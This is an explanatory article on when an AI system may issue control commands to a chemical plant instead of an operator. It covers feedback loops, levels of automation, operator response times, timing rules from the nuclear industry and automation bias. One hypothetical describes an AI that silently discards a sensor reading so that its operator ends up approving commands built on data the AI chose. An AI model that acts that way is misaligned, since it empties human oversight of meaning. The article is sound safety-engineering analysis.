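# When an AI system may take control action in place of a plant operator

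## Open loops, closed loops and the person who passes on commands

Process plants make fuels, fertilisers, plastics and medicines by heating, mixing, reacting and separating materials. Automatic controllers make most of the minute-to-minute adjustments, moving valves and pumps to keep measured temperatures, pressures, levels and flows near chosen targets. Operators in a control room watch the controllers, choose many of the targets and step in when something goes wrong. Many companies have added AI systems that learn from the plant's recorded data. These systems can estimate quantities that no instrument measures and work out better targets than the ones in use.

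An AI system's output can appear on a screen, where an operator reads it and decides whether to enter it, or it can go straight into the control system. Engineers call the first arrangement "open loop" and the second "closed loop". Both terms also have older, more exact meanings in control theory, which are different from the ones used here.

### Feedback in a cruise control

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of an international technical report on AI and safety, borrows a simple cruise control from a textbook by Franklin and colleagues. Let *r* be the speed the driver asks for, *y* the speed of the car, *u* the throttle command and *w* the slope of the road. The car obeys

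y = 10(u − 0.5w)

so each unit of throttle adds 10 units of speed and each unit of slope takes away 5. The equation leaves out the time the car needs to speed up or slow down, and *y* is the speed at which it settles.

A designer who trusts this equation can work out the throttle in advance. On a level road y = 10u, so the right command is u = r/10. Putting that into the equation gives

y = 10(r/10 − 0.5w) = r − 5w.

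With the dial set to 65, the car travels at exactly 65 on a flat road. A slope of 1 slows it to 60, and it stays there because the controller receives no measurement of speed and so cannot correct the drop.

Now let the controller measure the speed and set the throttle at 100 times the shortfall, u = 100(r − y). Ladkin shows this version as a block diagram and notes that simultaneous equations will solve it, but he does not work the solution out. It is short:

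y = 10(100(r − y) − 0.5w)

y = 1000r − 1000y − 5w

1001y = 1000r − 5w

y = (1000r − 5w)/1001

At a dial setting of 65, the car settles at about 64.935 on the flat and 64.930 on the slope. The hill that slowed the car by 5 units now slows it by 5/1001, or about 0.005. The car never quite reaches 65, because this kind of controller keeps the throttle open only while there is a shortfall. Industrial controllers usually remove the remaining error by adding a term that builds up for as long as any error persists.

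Feedback also makes up for a designer's wrong assumptions. If the engine has worn so that each unit of throttle yields 9 units of speed instead of 10, the precomputed throttle gives a speed of 58.5 on a level road. The controller with feedback gives 64.93, almost the same as before, even though it has no information about the wear. This correction is very important in chemical plants, because catalysts age, pipes foul and raw materials vary from one delivery to the next.

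The algebra assumes that the controller works from the car's present speed. If every reading arrives one step late, the same controller turns a deviation of 0.01 into one of 10 in the opposite direction, and then into one of 10,000. To keep the car steady, the designer would have to cut the multiplier from 100 to below 0.1. With the precomputed throttle plus a correction of 0.05 times the shortfall, the hill would still slow the car by 3.3 units. A real car's inertia makes the problem less severe, but in general a controller that receives late readings has to respond more gently, so it corrects less of the deviation.

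### Two meanings of "open loop"

In control theory, a loop is closed when a measurement of the result helps to set the next command. In plant practice, the terms instead describe whether an AI's output goes directly to the control system or to a person. Imubit, which sells AI controllers to refineries and chemical plants, reserves "closed loop" for an AI that writes its setpoints directly to the control system. (A setpoint is the target value, such as a temperature or a flow, that a lower-level controller holds.) McKinsey's paper *AI* uses "open-loop set point recommendations" for recommendations that go to a person.

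Suppose an AI reads a temperature at noon and recommends more cooling. The operator agrees and enters the new setpoint, the temperature falls, and at 12:05 the AI bases its next recommendation on the lower reading. A control theorist would call this a closed loop because the result of one recommendation feeds back into the next. A vendor, who uses the term differently, would call it open because the feedback depends on a person entering the setpoint.

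People closed control loops long before computers did. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes someone tending an oven who reads the thermometer, compares the reading with a target temperature they have in mind, and turns dials or opens vents to narrow the gap. If an AI does the comparing instead, the information takes almost the same route, because it still passes through the person before it reaches the dial.

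The opposite combination also exists. A program might calculate a whole day's feed rates from a recipe and send them to the plant one after another without checking any results. Plant engineers could call this closed loop because no person passes on the commands, but in control theory it is open loop, like the cruise control that lost 5 units on the hill.

Feedback through a person comes later than automatic feedback, it stops whenever the operator is busy elsewhere, and the operator may change the command on the way. An operator can also make only so many changes in a given time. Imubit describes a model whose advice would require the console operator to move a dozen variables every five minutes, which the company considers unrealistic even for the best operator. Imubit has an interest in saying so, since it sells the alternative, but following that advice would mean making one change every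 25 seconds, all shift, on top of the operator's other work.

### The command broker

The person who receives the AI's proposed command and decides whether it goes to the plant can be called a command broker. The term is uncommon and has no clear origin in the published literature. Industry uses the term "advisory mode", and writers on AI policy use "human in the loop". According to an article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), a trade magazine for the refining industry, controllers start in advisory mode so that operators can compare the AI's guidance with their own intuition before anyone closes the loop. Other systems are meant to remain advisory. *AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing* presents a "lead advisor" for an oil-producing plant, which uses sensor data to learn how the plant's subsystems behave and recommends, in near real time, setpoints that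 should yield more barrels a day.

A broker first compares the AI's proposal with the state of the plant, including things the AI may have no data on, such as a fitter working on a pump or a valve that has begun to stick. The broker then decides whether to enter the command, alter it, put it off or refuse it, and afterwards watches what the plant does.

"Human in the loop" is a poor name for this role because it covers too much. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that it sometimes means a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, which gives "a veneer of human oversight" to an automatic process. At other times it means a person who makes a real decision every time, with the AI as an aid. Both are command brokers because the command waits for them, but whether the wait does any good depends on what they are able to judge.

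*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual framework for AI agents in energy systems, describes the human as a gate on the loop. In every arrangement the AI runs its full loop, from gathering information to working out a plan. The arrangements differ in where its output becomes an action with no person in between. The paper argues that when a power grid is rescheduled within the day, with a new cycle every fifteen minutes, a person who must digest and act on every result cannot keep up. It offers no experiment to support this, and dispatching power is different work from running a reactor, but in both cases the pace of the commands has to be compared with the pace at which a person can handle them.

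### The layers of control in a plant

The example used from here on is an invented reactor with illustrative numbers. A liquid flows steadily into a stirred vessel, where it reacts and gives off heat. Water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. The reactor normally runs at 80 °C, and an alarm sounds at 90 °C. At 100 °C, a safety trip shuts the feed valve and opens the cooling fully. A safety trip is a separate automatic system that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. At 120 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it, and rising pressure may burst the vessel. The danger comes from a feedback loop in the chemistry, in which a hotter mixture reacts faster and so becomes hotter still.

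Several controllers run such a plant. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes a hierarchy in which each layer sets targets for the layer below, which works on a shorter time scale. The table also includes the alarm and the trip, which are outside that hierarchy.

| Layer | Task | Time scale | On the example reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
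| Real-time optimisation | Find the most profitable steady operating point | Hours to days | Choose the production target |
| Supervisory control | Bring the plant to that point within its limits | Typically minutes | Choose setpoints for feed flow and jacket temperature |
| Regulatory control | Hold each setpoint against disturbances | Seconds | Move the feed and cooling valves |
| Alarm and operator | Bring a person's judgement to bear | As long as the person takes | Sound at 90 °C |
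| Safety trip | Bring the plant to a safe state | Acts only at its limit | Stop the feed and cool fully at 100 °C |

At the regulatory layer, each loop works like a car's cruise control. For example, a flow meter measures the feed, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint and opens or closes a valve slightly. The controller is usually a PID controller, which adds up three corrections: one proportional to the present error, one to the accumulated error (the integral term), and one to the error's rate of change (the derivative term).

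The supervisory layer often uses model predictive control. The controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to calculate the sequence of moves that would bring the plant closest to its targets over a coming period without breaking any limit. It carries out only the first move, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. This is feedback control because each new plan starts from the plant's measured state.

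Real-time optimisation, one layer up, calculates which steady state would earn the most at current prices for raw materials and products, and sends the result to the layer below. It does not model how the plant changes over time.

The regulatory loops, the alarms and usually the supervisory layer belong to what engineers call the basic control system, the automatic controls that keep the process at its setpoints. The trip is separate. It has its own thermometer and its own means of shutting off the feed, and it takes no action during normal operation.

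### Where machine learning can enter

Himmel and colleagues find a possible use for machine learning in every layer of the hierarchy and in the monitoring that supplies the layers with data. The important factor for authority is how far an error can spread before a person sees it, which depends on whether the AI makes estimates, gives advice, changes setpoints or moves valves.

An AI can be part of an automatic control loop without issuing any commands, if it supplies an estimate that the controller uses as an input. In the example reactor, no instrument measures how much unreacted liquid has built up in the vessel, but a trained model could infer it from temperatures and flows. An operator who sees the estimate on a display can doubt it, but an automatic controller acts on it within seconds, so a wrong estimate moves the valves just as a wrong command would.

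An advisory AI gives its output to a command broker. Even good advice has to fit the plant's constraints. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial AI advice, lists these as safety functions, operating procedures, alarm rules, sensor limits and the authority of each person's role. For example, a recommendation to raise the feed may be chemically correct, but the operator on shift may have no authority to follow it.

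Moving setpoints is the most common form of direct action. The AI writes a target, and a conventional regulatory loop adjusts the valve to reach it. *OperAItor* (2026) gives a narrow form of this access to a language model agent that handles faults in a chemical process. The agent may return a plan with at most three commands, such as a new production target, a standby pump to start, or a new setpoint for one of eight regulatory loops within a fixed range. Its interface does not let it write to the plant's physical inputs, retune the loops, change the protection thresholds or bypass the safety system. A check confirms that each command is of a permitted kind, but *OperAItor* notes that passing this check does not show that the command will bring the process back under control or prevent a trip. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*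 (2026) also tests a language model above the regulatory layer, through an interface that has no way to express a direct command to an actuator.

When an AI moves the valves itself, it replaces the regulatory controller. Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer (2022), in *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, cite computing times below 10 milliseconds for deep neural networks on suitable hardware, which is fast enough for many processes. They worry about testing, because even a systematic trial of the inputs can miss a region where the network behaves badly. For safety-critical processes, they accept such a controller only with a conventional fallback or a fixed limit on its influence. NASA tried a similar arrangement in the early 2000s, according to Ladkin, when it flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network adjusting the control commands. He observes that a controller in this position plays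 a major part in the safety of the whole system, since a wrong command to the actuators changes what the vehicle does.

Schöning and colleagues also cover the use of AI to tune a conventional controller, for instance by choosing the three multipliers of a PID loop. If the AI does this once, before start-up, engineers can test the result like any other tuning. If it keeps retuning while the plant runs, it affects every command the loop sends, even though it issues none itself. Schöning and colleagues advised against this for time-critical and safety-critical processes, again because nobody can simulate or test all the behaviours that might result.

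### Three arrangements and ten levels

Most ways of using an AI that produces commands fit one of three arrangements. In advisory mode, the AI proposes commands and a command broker decides whether to pass them on. In a supervised closed loop, the AI sends commands itself while a person watches and can intervene. In an unsupervised closed loop, the AI sends commands while nobody is watching, or while nobody watching could intervene in time.

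Supervision of this kind is much older than today's AI systems. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's 1992 definition, in which operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop". Operators of plants with ordinary automatic controls already work this way. With an AI at the supervisory layer, they oversee more of the work instead of doing it.

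One system can offer more than one arrangement. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes training software for air separation plants, built on model predictive control. Its "advisor" recommends the next move on request, but the trainee makes every move by hand. Its "safety supervisor" takes control when the trainee hands it over, and later returns it. In the example shown, an analyser reading kept rising for a while after the handover because the process responds slowly, and then the supervisor brought conditions back to normal. While the reading was still rising, an observer would have found it hard to tell whether the takeover was working.

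*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out a finer scale with ten levels of automation. Later authors have reworded the levels several times. The familiar version is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions |
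| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

Advisory mode covers levels 2 to 5. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a plant, although the two screens might look nearly identical, each showing a proposed command with a button beside it. If the operator is on the telephone and does not respond, the system holds the command back at level 5 but carries it out at level 6.

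Whether a closed loop is supervised depends on staffing, displays and the time available, which neither the system's level on the scale nor a description of its software includes. For example, a system at level 7 reports everything it does, but no one receives the report if the control room is empty.

A single number for a whole system can also hide differences between the parts of its work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore gives a separate level to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Suppose the example reactor has two thermometers that disagree, and the AI discards one reading without telling anyone. It then calculates a cooling setpoint, shows it to the operator and waits for approval. On the ten-level scale this is a level 5 system, which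 makes the operator appear firmly in charge. When each stage is rated separately, the choice of action is at a moderate level but the acquisition of information is almost fully automatic, so the operator is approving commands based on a temperature the AI selected. If the AI kept the wrong reading, the approval step will probably not reveal it.

Even the four-stage version has critics. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, agree with Kaber, another researcher, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and that their predictions often fail to match real operations. Manheim and Homewood report a related criticism that level scales focus on deciding and acting, while many failures arise earlier, when people are working out what is going on. These objections apply to using a level to predict how well people and machines will perform together.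 The stages are still useful for describing who does what, provided someone fills them in separately for each of the AI's functions.

### Four decisions at the example reactor

In the example reactor, the AI works at the supervisory layer. Every five minutes it reads the plant's measurements and proposes setpoints for the feed flow and the jacket temperature. Without the AI, the operator would set the feed flow, and a conventional controller would adjust the jacket temperature based on the reactor temperature. The table shows four decisions that might come up in a single shift, again with illustrative numbers.

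| The AI's decision | Who or what could issue the command |
|---|---|
| Lower the jacket setpoint by 1 °C because the reactor has drifted to 82 °C | The operator, the AI, or the conventional temperature controller |
| Raise the feed by 2% because there is cooling to spare | The operator, or the AI |
| Halve the feed because the reactor has passed 90 °C | The operator, the AI, or a fixed rule in the basic control system; at 100 °C the trip stops the feed regardless |
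| Restore the feed once the reactor is back at 80 °C | The operator, or the AI |

Zhang and colleagues propose three criteria for choosing the person's role: how much information the decision requires from different parts of the system, how hard an error would be to undo, and how much time the person has to react. For the reactor, these criteria lead to a different answer for each row.

The jacket adjustment is small, frequent and easy to reverse, and a conventional controller could make it without any AI. A broker who approved every such change would spend the shift on corrections that individually matter little. Raising the feed earns money but adds heat. If the broker takes twenty minutes to decide on it, the plant loses only a little production, and the broker may know that the cooling pump is due for maintenance that afternoon.

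Waiting carries a different risk once the reactor is above 90 °C, because the temperature may keep rising while the proposal is on the screen. An unnecessary cut reduces output somewhat, but if a needed cut comes too late, the trip will be the next thing to act.

Restoring the feed carries a different risk from cutting it. If the vessel has cooled too far, the reaction will have slowed and unreacted liquid may have collected in it. That liquid can release its heat all at once when the temperature recovers. The thermometer can read a normal 80 °C even when the liquid has built up. This decision needs more information than the other three and allows the most time to gather it, so a plant could sensibly leave it to a broker even if it lets the AI cut the feed by itself.

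## How long a person has to act

Zhang and colleagues propose three criteria, of which the first to check is the time a person has to react. If the reactor will trip before the operator can finish reading a proposal, the operator's knowledge of the plant cannot help. The check compares the time available for each decision with the time the operator needs. Engineers can calculate the time available from the behaviour of the process, but they have to study people doing the work to learn how much time an operator needs.

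### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time from a failure to the hazardous event if no safeguard acts. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, take their definition from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety trips in the process industries, and give a quick way to estimate the figure:

time = (dangerous value − alarm value) / rate of change

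Their formula counts time from the alarm, although the definition counts it from the failure. Suppose the example reactor loses its cooling water while running at 80 °C and then warms by 1 °C a minute, an illustrative rate. The definition gives 40 minutes until the reactor reaches 120 °C, and the formula gives 30. On a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis (2025), a member of the IEC 61511 committee said that people often misuse the term "process safety time", and that the committee was defining a new term, Maximum Equipment Response Time, for the next edition. Anyone given a figure for process safety time should ask which event it is measured from.

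An article in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides the period at the trip setting, into the time before the trip acts and the time it then has to take effect. The illustrative figures for the reactor below, in minutes, also divide the period at the alarm.

| Interval | Warming at 1 °C a minute | Warming at 2.5 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to alarm (80 to 90 °C) | 10 | 4 |
| Alarm to trip (90 to 100 °C) | 10 | 4 |
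| Trip to hazard (100 to 120 °C) | 20 | 8 |
| Whole process safety time | 40 | 16 |

An operator who relies on the alarm has only the minutes between the alarm and the trip at 100 °C to avoid a shutdown. The time after that is needed for the trip to work. Opening the cooling valve has no effect without cooling water, so the trip has to stop the feed early enough for the liquid already in the vessel to react without reaching 120 °C.

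An operator may have no sign of trouble before the alarm sounds. *Alarm Response Time*, a glossary entry from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), covers the time from when a condition becomes abnormal until the alarm begins. Sometimes the alarm never sounds, as happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England. Akintoye and Harrow recount that a failed level sensor there kept a tank's high-level alarm silent. An independent switch that should have stopped the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

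### From the alarm to an effect on the plant

Akintoye and Harrow divide the operator's work into four steps, "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act", and the plant then needs time to respond. Suppose the operator at the example reactor takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 5 minutes to diagnose the fault and choose a remedy, and 1 minute to enter a command that cuts the feed. The temperature keeps rising for another 2 minutes while liquid already in the vessel reacts. These illustrative times add up to 9 minutes, which leaves 1 minute before the trip.

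EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines "operator response time" as the time between the alarm and the moment when action is required to prevent the consequences, not the time an operator takes to respond. At the reactor it is 8 minutes, because the plant's lag uses up the last 2 of the 10 minutes. The operator needs 7 of those 8 minutes.

If the reactor warms at 2.5 °C a minute, the time between alarm and trip falls to 4 minutes. The lag takes 2 of them, leaving the operator 2 minutes for work that takes 7. The trip will shut the feed while the operator is still working out what has happened. The operator has enough time only if the reactor warms no faster than about 1.1 °C a minute, so even the successful case depends on the plant warming almost exactly as expected.

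A constant rate also flatters the operator, because a real runaway accelerates. As a rule of thumb, chemists expect a reaction to go about twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming. Suppose the reactor's heating rate follows that rule and is 1 °C a minute as the temperature passes 90 °C. At a temperature T, the rate in degrees a minute is then

2^((T − 90)/10)

and adding up the time for each small step from 90 to 100 °C gives

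(10 / ln 2) × (1 − 1/2) ≈ 7.2 minutes.

The operator who needs 9 minutes is now too late. The time before the trip shrinks even more, because the temperature now rises from 100 to 120 °C in 5.4 minutes instead of 20. An operator who, at the alarm, extended the recent readings in a straight line would expect at least 10 minutes before the trip.

For this reason, Akintoye and Harrow treat the simple formula as a first estimate and then simulate each fault on a dynamic model of the plant. They applied the method to a distillation column in a design for a para-xylene plant and worked through three faults. In the first, a closed refrigerant valve let a compressor's outlet temperature climb from the 80 °C alarm towards the 120 °C limit. In the second, a blocked outlet at the top of the column raised the pressure from 0.9 to 5.3 bar above atmospheric. The third combined a loss of feed with a failed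 level transmitter, which drained the bottom of the column.

All three faults left operators far less than the 20 to 30 minutes that Akintoye and Harrow cite as the recommended minimum for an alarm that serves as a safety layer. They concluded that no alarm could serve as one for these faults. The minimum comes from the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems, so a designer should check it against the edition in force. The example reactor's alarm also falls short of this minimum, even at 1 °C a minute. The alarm is still worth having because a quick operator may avoid a shutdown, but nobody should count on the operator's response to prevent the hazard.

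An advisory AI could shorten the longest step, the diagnosis. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested this with 47 chemical engineering students in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. Both groups had on-screen procedures, and one also had a suggestion box that named the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm, and gave the value to enter. The group with the suggestion box took its first and last control actions sooner and recovered the plant faster. But the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups, and the students with the AI scored lower on questionnaires about their awareness of the situation. Abbas and colleagues compared the groups on normalised scales, so the result cannot be converted into minutes saved, and students may respond differently from experienced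 operators.

If the reactor's temperature rises at 2.5 °C a minute, there are 4 minutes between the alarm and the trip. Even if an AI did all the diagnosis, the operator would need 1 minute to notice the alarm and 1 to enter the command, and the lag would take the other 2. That would leave no time to check the AI's proposal before approving it. If the AI sent the command itself at the moment of the alarm, only the lag would remain, and the feed cut would take effect with 2 minutes to spare. Above 5 °C a minute, even a command sent instantly at 90 °C would come too late to avoid the trip.

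### Approval as a delay in ordinary control

Most commands correct small drifts rather than respond to emergencies, and an operator can take a few minutes over one without putting anyone in danger. The delay still affects the control loop, because the correction is then based on an out-of-date measurement.

A simple equation shows how much delay a loop can tolerate. Let *x* be the reactor's deviation from its target temperature, *k* the strength of the correction and *D* the delay between a measurement and the effect of the command that answers it:

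dx/dt = −k x(t − D)

The temperature moves back towards the target at a rate of *k* times the deviation *D* minutes earlier. If *k* is 0.1 per minute and there is no delay, the deviation shrinks at a rate of 10% of its current size per minute, and the temperature settles smoothly.

To find what a delay does, try a solution of the form x = e^(st), where a negative *s* means that the deviation dies away. Substituting it into the equation gives

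s = −k e^(−sD).

A deviation that dies away without crossing the target needs a real, negative *s*. Writing s = −a turns the condition into

k = a e^(−aD).

The right-hand side is largest when a = 1/D, where it equals 1/(eD). A larger *k* has no real solution, so the temperature can avoid overshooting only if

kD ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

With a longer delay the temperature swings from one side of the target to the other. At first each swing is smaller than the last. The boundary between shrinking and growing swings is a steady oscillation, for which s = iω. Substituting this and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

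cos(ωD) = 0 and ω = k sin(ωD).

The smallest delay that satisfies both has ωD = π/2 and ω = k, so the loop is stable only if

kD < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

With *k* at 0.1 per minute, the temperature overshoots once the delay exceeds 3.7 minutes, and the swings grow once it exceeds 15.7 minutes.

The swings occur because the controller keeps correcting a deviation that no longer exists. Suppose the reactor has been 2 °C above its target and the delay is 10 minutes. The loop cools it by 0.2 °C a minute for the first 10 minutes, which brings it to the target. But the commands now taking effect are based on readings from 10 minutes earlier, when the reactor was still too warm. The cooling continues at a slowing rate, and after another 10 minutes the reactor is 1 °C too cold. The loop then starts responding to readings below the target, and the temperature overshoots in the other direction. People do the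 same in an unfamiliar shower when they keep turning the tap towards hot because the warmer water has not yet reached them.

The delay in the equation includes the plant's own lag. If the 2 minutes of lag from the earlier example behave as a pure delay, the temperature will start to overshoot when an operator takes more than 1.7 minutes to read, judge and enter each correction. The real limit is shorter, because the equation treats corrections as continuous and the AI's five-minute cycle adds some waiting. Approval times also vary, so a loop that settles well on a quiet morning may swing in the afternoon, when the operator is busy and proposals wait for 12 minutes.

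As with the cruise control, a longer delay requires a gentler correction. With a delay of 10 minutes, *k* would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.037 per minute to prevent overshoot. A disturbance that steadily pushes the temperature up by 0.1 °C a minute would then hold the reactor 2.7 °C above its target instead of 1 °C. An AI could also base each command on the reactor's expected state when the command takes effect, but this requires knowing the delay, and an operator's delay is hard to predict.

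### How the nuclear industry counts the minutes

Nuclear engineers have had written rules since at least 1984 on when a design may depend on a person. That year's edition of the American Nuclear Society standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, set minimum response times that a designer had to allow before counting on an operator's action in the safety analysis. If the plant could not wait that long, an automatic system had to act or the designers had to change the design. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, describes these as simple timing requirements for preliminary design, with conservative margins.

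The standard has since changed its emphasis. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) still specified times that a design had to meet to receive credit. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), was written in 2019 and reaffirmed by the society in October 2024. It covers criteria and methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time requirements of manual actions. A citation of ANSI/ANS-58.8 for a particular number of minutes should therefore name the edition.

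In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. The design should then need no human action for about 30 minutes. Where an operator has to act, the plant's owner must show that the time available exceeds the time required. The time available comes from engineering models of the fault, and the time required comes from task analysis, simulation or observation.

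The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association also uses 30 minutes but, as ONR points out, counts from the event that starts the accident, whereas ONR counts from when the operator becomes aware of it. The example reactor warms at 1 °C a minute, so it would reach 110 °C 30 minutes after the loss of cooling and 120 °C 30 minutes after the alarm. By 120 °C, the trip should already have prevented the hazard. The reactor needs an automatic trip under either convention.

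Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which ONR also quotes, gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. The difference would matter at the reactor if the remedy were to turn a hand valve outside the control room. Instead of the single minute allowed for entering a command, the operator would need time to find a colleague, explain the problem and wait for that person to reach the valve.

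The 30 minutes are a cautious design assumption, not a measurement of how fast operators work. ONR applies them when it judges whether a plant can withstand the faults its designers planned for, but asks for realistic times in estimates of accident probability. It also accepts that the period may have limited value at simpler facilities, where diagnosis is easier, provided the owner justifies the departure. A chemical company with one small reactor might make that case. Operators may also act sooner than 30 minutes. ONR wants them to be able to start a safety system at any time, but unable to cancel one that has correctly started.

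ONR is revising its underlying principles, and its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a consultation edition, so British readers should check whether the final text keeps the time rule.

### Milford Haven and the alarm flood

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes a vessel that kept receiving liquid while a faulty valve held its outlet shut. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which was not designed for it, and a pipe failed.

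Five hours is ten times the nuclear allowance. The count starts with the storm, so some of that time may have passed before the fault that mattered, but the operators also had trouble using the time they had. The control system showed the shut valve as open. The control panel graphics lacked the process overview that operators needed, which would have made it harder to see that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving. The number of alarms also made the operators' response less effective. HSE also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

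An alarm flood is a burst of more alarms than an operator can read and act on as they arrive. Suppose a reactor trips 10 minutes after a cooling alarm, and an operator normally needs 9 minutes to respond. If a power failure stops the cooling pump and sets off 30 alarms across the plant, an operator who spends 10 seconds on each loses 5 minutes before starting the diagnosis. The response then takes 14 minutes, so the reactor trips before the operator can finish.

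Software can read 30 alarms almost at once, so an AI could help by picking out the ones that matter. But if it accepted the false signal that the valve was open, it would have the same false information as the operator, and its advice might make the error look better supported. To find the fault, it would have to compare the signal with other evidence, such as a rising level in the vessel.

A company that wants to know how long its operators need to respond should time them under poor conditions as well as good ones. An exercise with one alarm, accurate instruments and an operator who expects the test will produce a response time close to the shortest possible.

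### Sorting decisions by time

A decision is too fast for a person if the plant would reach its limit before even a well-prepared operator could respond. It is slow enough to wait for an operator's approval if the operator could still respond in time during an alarm flood, with the fault developing at its fastest credible rate. For decisions in between, an operator would respond in time only under favorable conditions. The table sorts the reactor's decisions into these three groups, again with illustrative times.

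| Decision | Time the plant allows | Time a person needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the jacket setpoint, with *k* at 0.1 per minute | 1.7 minutes before overshoot begins | 2 to 3 minutes | Too fast to approve each command |
| Halve the feed after the alarm, warming at 1 °C a minute | 10 minutes | 9 minutes, or 14 in an alarm flood | Between |
| Halve the feed after the alarm, warming at 2.5 °C a minute | 4 minutes | 9 minutes | Too fast |
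| Raise the feed by 2% | Hours, at the cost of some production | 20 minutes | Slow enough |
| Restore the feed after a cut | Hours, at the cost of some production | As long as it takes to check for unreacted liquid | Slow enough |

Halving the feed appears twice because a person may have time to give that command in one fault but not in another. The operator may not know which fault has occurred when the alarm sounds, so whether the operator or the AI system makes the decision has to depend on the fastest fault expected at the plant.

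For a decision in between, engineers can try to gain time. Moving the alarm from 90 to 85 °C would give the operator 15 minutes if the temperature rises 1 °C a minute, though the alarm would sound more often for harmless drifts. Engineers can also choose what happens if nobody answers. A proposal to halve the feed could go ahead after 2 minutes unless the operator vetoes it, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. That default suits a feed cut, but it would be a poor choice for restoring the feed, because the feed would restart if the operator didn't respond, and that could release the heat stored in unreacted liquid.

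Harel's *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* reviews shipping and aviation accidents and proposes a similar boundary: automation should override a person only when preventing an accident requires immediate action. These cases are weak evidence for the rule because they come from transport and, by Harel's own account, seem to lead to conflicting conclusions. The response times at the reactor are stronger evidence for it.

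If a person can't make a decision fast enough, that is a reason to automate it, but the automatic system need not be an AI. With the temperature rising at 2.5 °C a minute, a fixed rule in the basic control system could halve the feed as soon as the temperature reached 90 °C, and the trip would still stop the feed at 100 °C. Both compare a temperature reading with a threshold, so engineers can write down exactly what each should do and test it with a false reading. The conventional temperature controller already makes the jacket adjustments within seconds.

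A learned controller might still do the job better than the fixed rule. It might detect the loss of cooling at 83 °C from the pattern of several measurements, or find a smaller feed cut that keeps the plant producing. The company would have to test whether it does. The operator's slowness is not evidence that it would, because the fixed rule acts as fast as the learned controller.

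## Whether approving each command makes the plant safer

The operator of the example reactor has plenty of time to approve or refuse a feed increase, or a restart of the feed after a cut, but that does not ensure that requiring approval makes the plant safer. An operator acting as command broker improves safety by stopping wrong commands, but will also stop or delay some right ones. The net effect depends on how often each happens, how much harm the wrong commands would have done, and how much harm results from stopping or delaying the right ones.

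### What a broker can add

A broker may have evidence that the AI lacks. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) notes that sensors give automatic control systems structured data about a limited set of quantities, while people take in information from many sources. The reactor's operator may have had a call from a colleague who smelled solvent near the vessel, or may remember that the last delivery from this supplier reacted faster than usual.

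Most of what an operator in a control room knows about the reactor's current state comes from instruments that also feed the AI. The company can give the AI some of the rest, for instance by connecting it to the maintenance schedule. The operator still has an advantage when they know something useful that nobody thought to record, but it is hard to say in advance how often that will happen.

People also make different mistakes from software. In Wen's comparison, a person is slower and less precise than the automatic system and liable to tire, but more flexible than the system's fixed logic. If the AI gets 10 commands in every 1,000 wrong and the broker independently misses 3 of those 10, only 3 wrong commands reach the plant.

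That multiplication fails if the AI's mistakes cause the broker's. Someone who reads the proposal before looking at the plant may start from the AI's conclusion and search for reasons to agree. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, but wrong advice made them much less likely than with no AI. The advice had changed the professionals' judgement, so they were not an independent check on it.

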